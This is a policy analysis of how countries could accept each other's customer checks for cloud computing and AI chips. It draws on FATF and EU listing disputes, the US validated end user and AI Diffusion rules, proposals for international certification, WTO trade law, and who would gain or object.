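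A grey listing probably reduces inflows in some countries, but 7.6 percent looks too high as a general estimate. These figures can't be applied to cloud computing. A grey listing imposes no formal restriction, so any harm comes from cautious banks and investors, whereas losing cloud recognition would immediately require C's providers to repeat their checks.

Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40 to 70 percent of their decline after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. C's providers might likewise close their accounts with B's resellers during a suspension and not reopen them afterwards. Even a short suspension of a whole country could therefore do lasting damage.

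### The EU's argument over its own list

The EU keeps a separate list of high-risk non-EU countries. Mairead McGuinness, then the EU's financial services commissioner, said that a listing was not a sanction and that its main consequence was stricter customer checks (McGuinness (2020)). A listing also restricts how organisations managing certain EU funds can do business with companies in the listed country. Under the EU's new rules, firms generally may not rely on customer checks made there.

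The first list, in 2016, followed the FATF's. In June 2018 the European Commission published criteria for adding countries based on its own assessment, and in February 2019 it named 23 jurisdictions, including Saudi Arabia, Panama and four US territories. The US Treasury and the Saudi government objected publicly. In March the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, unanimously rejected the list. It said the process had not been transparent enough and had not respected the countries' right to be heard.

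The Council had a reasonable complaint about procedure. But its members also had trade and diplomatic relations with the listed countries, and the published criteria did not protect the Commission from their objections. According to *EU policy towards high risk third countries* (Oană-Piasetskyi, 2024), a presentation by a Commission official, the European Parliament disagreed with the Council.

The Commission changed its method in 2020. It now normally lists any country that the FATF lists. Before adding others, it shows them its preliminary findings and gives them 12 months to deal with its concerns.

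The next major dispute was about removing countries. In March 2024 the Commission tried to take Barbados, Gibraltar, Panama, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates off the list, after the FATF had taken them off its own, and to add Kenya and Namibia. Parliament rejected the changes in April. Albuquerque (2025), McGuinness's successor, said the Commission had spent months working with Parliament and the countries on Parliament's concerns. The five countries came off the list only in the summer of 2025, and Kenya and Namibia were added that August.

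Countries with the same FATF status can also receive different treatment from the EU. Bulgaria and Monaco were both on the grey list until October 2026, but only Monaco was on the EU's list, because Bulgaria is an EU member. Candidates for membership can be exempt too. According to the European Commission, the EU added Russia to its list in January 2026, although Russia is on neither of the FATF's lists.

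Published criteria still have some value, because a country can see what it must change and outsiders can see when politicians depart from the rules. But C's government should expect similar pressure if it has to declare a friendly country's cloud checks defective, and it would find it easier to suspend three named resellers.

### Can a threat be believable without scaring off business?

B's government will take C's threat seriously only if C would lose less by carrying it out than by doing nothing. Suppose that ending recognition of B would cost C's data centres $100 million a year in lost business, while B's bad checks cause C an expected $40 million a year in harm. B's officials can make the same calculation and may conclude that C will never act. But if one careless reseller accounts for $5 million of the business and $15 million of the harm, B's officials can see that C has a good reason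 to suspend that reseller.

C could also make withdrawal automatic, as the United States did with its trading ban on companies whose auditors it could not inspect. This would make it harder for officials to back down, but also to forgive a harmless breach.

But if C withdraws recognition too easily, businesses will not build anything on it. Suppose the $2 million system in the earlier example, which saves a reseller $500,000 a year, lasts six years. With no risk of withdrawal it saves $3 million. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that C withdraws recognition, and the reseller then loses that year's saving and all later ones, the expected saving is:

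$500,000 × (0.9 + 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … + 0.9<sup>6</sup>) ≈ $2.1 million

The system barely pays for itself. If the yearly risk is 20 percent, it would be expected to save about $1.5 million, and the reseller should not build it.

An expiry date strengthens C's threat to withdraw recognition more than it helps the reseller. Recognition ends unless C renews it, so C can let it lapse without accusing B of anything. But C can also use each renewal to demand something unrelated, as the EU did with Swiss stock exchanges. C could reduce the reseller's uncertainty by granting longer terms and announcing its decision a year before the old term ends.

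Partial suspension is probably the best response to most failures. C could suspend recognition for one reseller, one kind of information or only rentals above a certain size. Each option disrupts C less than a full withdrawal, so the threat is more credible, and resellers with good checks keep their business. For the same reason, C might use partial suspension too often. Customers with something to hide could also move to another of B's resellers, so partial suspension would not be enough if B's regulator had stopped supervising resellers altogether.

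An independent panel chosen by both countries would reassure resellers most. It could decide whether the files were defective and whether B had fixed the problem. Courts already do something similar, but they can end an arrangement abruptly, as the EU's top court did with two data agreements. A panel could set a transition period. But it would be too slow for an emergency, and few governments would let outsiders overrule them on national security.

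C could therefore suspend first and go to the panel afterwards. An emergency suspension might lapse after 60 days unless the panel agreed that the checks were defective. If C still wanted to exclude B's customers for national security reasons, it could do so openly under its own admission policy, without claiming that the checks by B's resellers were defective.

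## What form could an agreement take, and who would gain from it?

A government could accept foreign checks on cloud customers on its own, by agreement with one country or several, by approving foreign providers one at a time, or by relying on an international body that certifies countries. Approving individual providers would probably be the quickest way to start, and the United States created a programme of this kind for data centres in 2024. Small providers and resellers could save the most per customer, and large providers the most in total. No estimate of the overall savings is publicly known. Some countries might spend more on auditing each other than their companies saved.

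### Five forms of agreement

In this table, country B checks the customers and country C accepts the checks, as before. The times are rough guesses based on precedents in other fields.

| Form | Who decides | Who audits | How soon it could start | How others join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral acceptance | C | C, with B's permission | Months, if C already knows B's system well | They ask C to assess them |
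| Agreement between two countries | B and C | Each audits the other | Two years or more | Each negotiates its own agreement |
| Arrangement among several countries | The members together | Teams from several members | Several years | They apply and pass an evaluation |
| Approval of individual providers | C, one company at a time | C, with B's permission | Months, once C has a programme | Any company in an eligible country applies |
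| International body that certifies countries | The body certifies, and each country decides what to allow | The body | Probably the longest | They apply for certification |

Two countries can fit an agreement closely to their own laws, but agreements between pairs multiply quickly. Ten countries would need 45 of them:

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

In a joint arrangement, the same ten countries would need only one set of rules and ten evaluations. But they would all have to agree on which facts a check must establish, and a member that wanted to suspend another might need the others' consent.

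If C approves individual resellers, it does not have to decide whether B's whole system is sound. It could start with B's three most careful resellers and ignore the rest. But C would do most of the supervision itself, so its costs would grow with every reseller it approves. Suppose it costs C $50,000 a year to assess one reseller and $1 million a year to assess B's regulator. Approving resellers individually would then be cheaper only if there were fewer than 20 of them.

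### The American programme for trusted data centres

The United States has long let approved foreign companies, called validated end users, receive American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the programme to data centres (Federal Register, 2024). Data centres could apply from any country where advanced chips required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

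An applicant had to give the Bureau a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prohibited this or there were other exceptional circumstances. It also had to describe its dealings with companies on American restricted lists, its physical security and cybersecurity, and how much computing power different uses would need. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application and could attach conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the data centre provided to companies from certain countries.

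Every six months, approved data centres had to report to the Bureau on their stock of chips, their use of computing power and their current customers. They also had to let American officials inspect their records on site. The Bureau could change, suspend or revoke an approval.

Officials reviewing an application also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. A company that wanted approval therefore needed the host government to approach the Commerce and State departments. Officials looked at the country's export controls too, so a data centre with excellent customer checks might be refused because of its government.

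Under this programme, US officials read the customer lists and decided whom to trust, so the United States was not accepting another government's checks. But the same combination could work for recognition if B's government promised to admit C's inspectors and report any changes in its law, and C then approved B's resellers individually.

C would need faster reporting, though. Under the American timetable, a data centre's report for January to June was due on 15 July. If the company from country A started its 30-day rental on 1 January, the report would arrive about five and a half months after the rental ended. And since the report had to list "current" customers, a data centre might leave out a customer that had already left. C could avoid both problems by requiring notice of large rentals before they began.

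The Bureau expected only about ten applications. Few small resellers could afford to prepare all the security plans it asked for, so the programme mainly suited companies with large data centres. There is little public evidence on how well it has worked.

### Country tiers that the United States never enforced

Three months later, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could obtain advanced chips with few restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries such as China remained largely cut off. Most other countries fell in between and faced a national limit of 790 million TPP on most chip imports through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s:

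790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

A government in the middle group could double this limit by reaching a security agreement with the United States. Companies could also get chips outside the limit by becoming validated end users. The rule revised the data-centre programme and gave approved companies until January 2026 to meet baseline security obligations (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

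The tiers did not measure the quality of customer checks. Ten EU countries were in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, although they shared a single market and many of the same laws. A data centre in Poland could have checked its customers exactly as a German one did and still have come under a national limit.

According to the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, companies had to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and some American allies had protested. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reports that AI infrastructure companies with projects in countries such as Malaysia, Brazil and India had lobbied against it, because it limited how much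 computing power they could install there and how they could use it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Because the Bureau never enforced it, there is no evidence on whether the offer of more chips would have persuaded governments to improve their checks. The new licence requirement now applies to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil but not India.

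### Deals with Gulf and Asian governments

After abandoning the tiers, the United States negotiated with some governments separately. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. They said they would jointly regulate access to its computing power and reserve it for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to the Emirati AI company G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

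These arrangements are closest to approving individual providers. The governments have published few details about how the companies must screen customers, and the United States is not known to have agreed to accept checks made under Emirati or Saudi law. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia also promised to help enforce American policy by cooperating on American export controls. The promise gives Malaysia no right to have its own checks accepted.

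### Proposals to certify countries

The most developed proposal for an international body covers more than customer checks. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight. It would cover all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. National regulators would still deal with companies, so a country with leading AI developers would not have to open them to foreign inspectors.

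Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. International penalties often fail because each country would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that every member would have to write them into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and members would have to act together to avoid imposing them.

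Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States also makes its own assessments and can stop airlines from starting new services to American airports if their home country does not meet the standards.

The organisation could add checks on cloud customers to its standards. If it certified B, C could let its providers accept files from B's resellers. The organisation could also monitor companies for governments that lacked inspectors, as Trager and colleagues suggest for developing countries. This would help a country that had just built its first large data centres.

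Trager and colleagues suggested starting with a small group of countries. They thought governments could agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, though the standards would take longer. Six months looks optimistic, given how long the FDA took to assess the EU's medicine inspectorates. Certifying a whole country would hide differences between its resellers, just as the EU's old list of equivalent countries hid differences between banks.

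*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* has the more ambitious aim of letting governments halt AI training that exceeds a set amount of computation. Its proposals include customer checks, a global chip registry and checks on where chips are after sale. One limit it mentions is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the company from A could just reach by running 2,000 H100s at full speed for 30 days. An expert panel would revise the limit as training methods improved.

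A regime meant to prevent a customer from training a model anywhere would need much wider participation than mutual recognition. If two countries accept each other's checks, they save their companies some work even if no other country joins. But if even one country with enough chips doesn't check customers, the customer could train the model there.

### What trade law asks of countries that choose partners

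Suppose C accepts checks from B but not from country D. Resellers in D then have higher costs than their competitors in B, and D might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article II of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) normally requires a member to treat services and suppliers from any other member no less favourably than similar ones from any other country.

Article VII allows more selective treatment, since a country may recognise licences granted or requirements met in a particular country, by agreement or by its own decision. Cantore's *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?* looks at this from the excluded country's side. Article VII seems to let a country recognise one partner's standards and not another's without breaching its obligations, but the country should not abuse this freedom.

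C would have several duties to countries it left out:

- If it made an agreement with B, it would have to give D an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join it or to reach a comparable one.
- If it accepted B's checks by its own decision, it would have to let D try to show that its checks deserved the same treatment.
- It could not use recognition to discriminate between countries in applying its standards, or as a disguised restriction on trade.
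- It would have to tell the WTO about negotiations early enough for other members to express an interest, and about any recognition it granted.

D could therefore make its case but would have no right to be accepted. C could refuse if D had no inspectors, but a refusal would be harder to defend if D's checks were as good as B's and C would not look at them. B and C could also sign an agreement that covered only cloud customer checks. Article V requires free trade agreements on services to have "substantial sectoral coverage", but *Magnificent Seven* points out that Article VII has no such requirement for mutual recognition agreements.

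Article VII may not apply, because it concerns the standards for authorising, licensing or certifying suppliers, whereas a customer check is about the buyer. C would have a better case for using it if C required resellers to be licensed and made proper customer checks a condition of the licence. If Article VII did not apply, D could rely on the general duty of equal treatment in Article II.

A dispute between Panama and Argentina shows how hard such a claim can be to win. Argentina imposed less favourable tax and financial rules on service suppliers from countries that did not exchange tax information with it. A WTO panel found that this breached the duty of equal treatment. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed the finding in 2016 because the panel had not properly established that suppliers from the two groups of countries were alike. C could similarly argue that a reseller with supervised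 checks is not like one without them.

C could also rely on the security exceptions in Article XIV bis. Under it, a country may take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". It may also withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests, so C might not have to explain what it knew about a reseller in D.

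Countries disagree about how far these exceptions go. In 2019 a WTO panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia interpreted almost identical wording in the agreement on goods and ruled that it could review whether an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself. D might gain little even from a favourable ruling, because the losing country can often block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019.

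The American remote-access rule restricts exports of chips, so it mostly raises questions under the WTO's rules on goods, which have their own security exception.

### What the public comments reveal about costs

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 21 comments when it first consulted on cloud customer checks in 2021. Most commenters expected compliance to be expensive and asked the government to weigh the cost against the benefit to national security. Some wanted providers to be free to adjust their checks to the risk. Others worried that collecting the data would conflict with European or Californian privacy law, or disrupt negotiations on data transfers between the United States and other countries.

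Commenters also disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped that a provider could avoid the full requirements by following a set of best practices, while some opposed any exemptions as contrary to the purpose of the checks. Recognition would probably divide them the same way, since it would also excuse a provider from a check, in this case because someone else had taken precautions.

The Bureau's 2024 proposal analysed the compliance costs that it expected at least some providers to face. The number of companies affected was very uncertain, with an upper estimate more than 70 times the lower one. The analysis also covered only the cost of new American checks. Estimating the savings from recognition would require knowing how often companies repeat a check that another country already requires, and such repetition will remain rare until more countries require checks.

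A simple calculation shows what else is missing. Suppose 20,000 customers a year would otherwise go through a second check that costs $500, and recognition removes 40 percent of the work. The companies would save $4 million:

20,000 × $500 × 0.40 = $4,000,000

If B and C together spent $3 million a year on audits, the net gain would be $1 million. With only 10,000 customers, the companies would save $2 million, and the agreement would cost $1 million more than it saved. These figures are invented because no public data exist on any of them. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of faster rentals and the harm from any dangerous customers who get through.

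### Who would gain and who would object

The form of an agreement would affect which companies gained. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to follow C's rules on top of B's. That is $5 per customer for a large provider with 40,000 customers in C, but $2,000 per customer for a reseller with 100, which might decide to stay out of C. If C recognised B's rules for all supervised resellers, small companies could enter C's market more easily. If C instead approved companies one at a time and asked for long applications, the large provider could spread the cost of applying across its customers, but the reseller might be no better off.

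Large providers would still have reasons to support recognition, because they sell in many countries and their customers dislike delays. But repeated checks protect them from some smaller competitors, so they might prefer individual approval to recognition of whole countries. They would also want to know that C would not withdraw recognition suddenly. Resellers would prefer recognition of whole countries, and would want a limit on what they would owe for an honest mistake.

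Security officials in C have the strongest reason to object, because B's resellers might not have access to the intelligence that would reveal a dangerous customer. But when a customer rents through a foreign reseller, C may currently learn only the reseller's name. An agreement could give C's inspectors access to the reseller's files, which would show them who was using the chips. In exchange, officials might accept B's evidence of identity, as long as they still decided whom to admit.

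Host countries want investment in data centres and a reliable supply of chips. Recognition could help them attract customers and show the United States that they do not tolerate evasion. In return, they would have to pay for their own inspectors, admit foreign inspectors, and perhaps ask customers questions that serve only another country's policy. A host with few chips might get better terms in a joint arrangement, where it would have a vote.

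Honest customers would send fewer documents and could start work sooner. This would matter most to start-ups and universities that rent chips for short periods, since a week's delay takes up a large part of a 30-day project. But more governments might see customers' ownership details and plans, and a mistake made in one country could count against a customer in others. If B's reseller wrongly recorded a Chinese parent company, every country that accepted the file might turn the customer away. Under separate checks, the customer would have another chance to show that the record was wrong.
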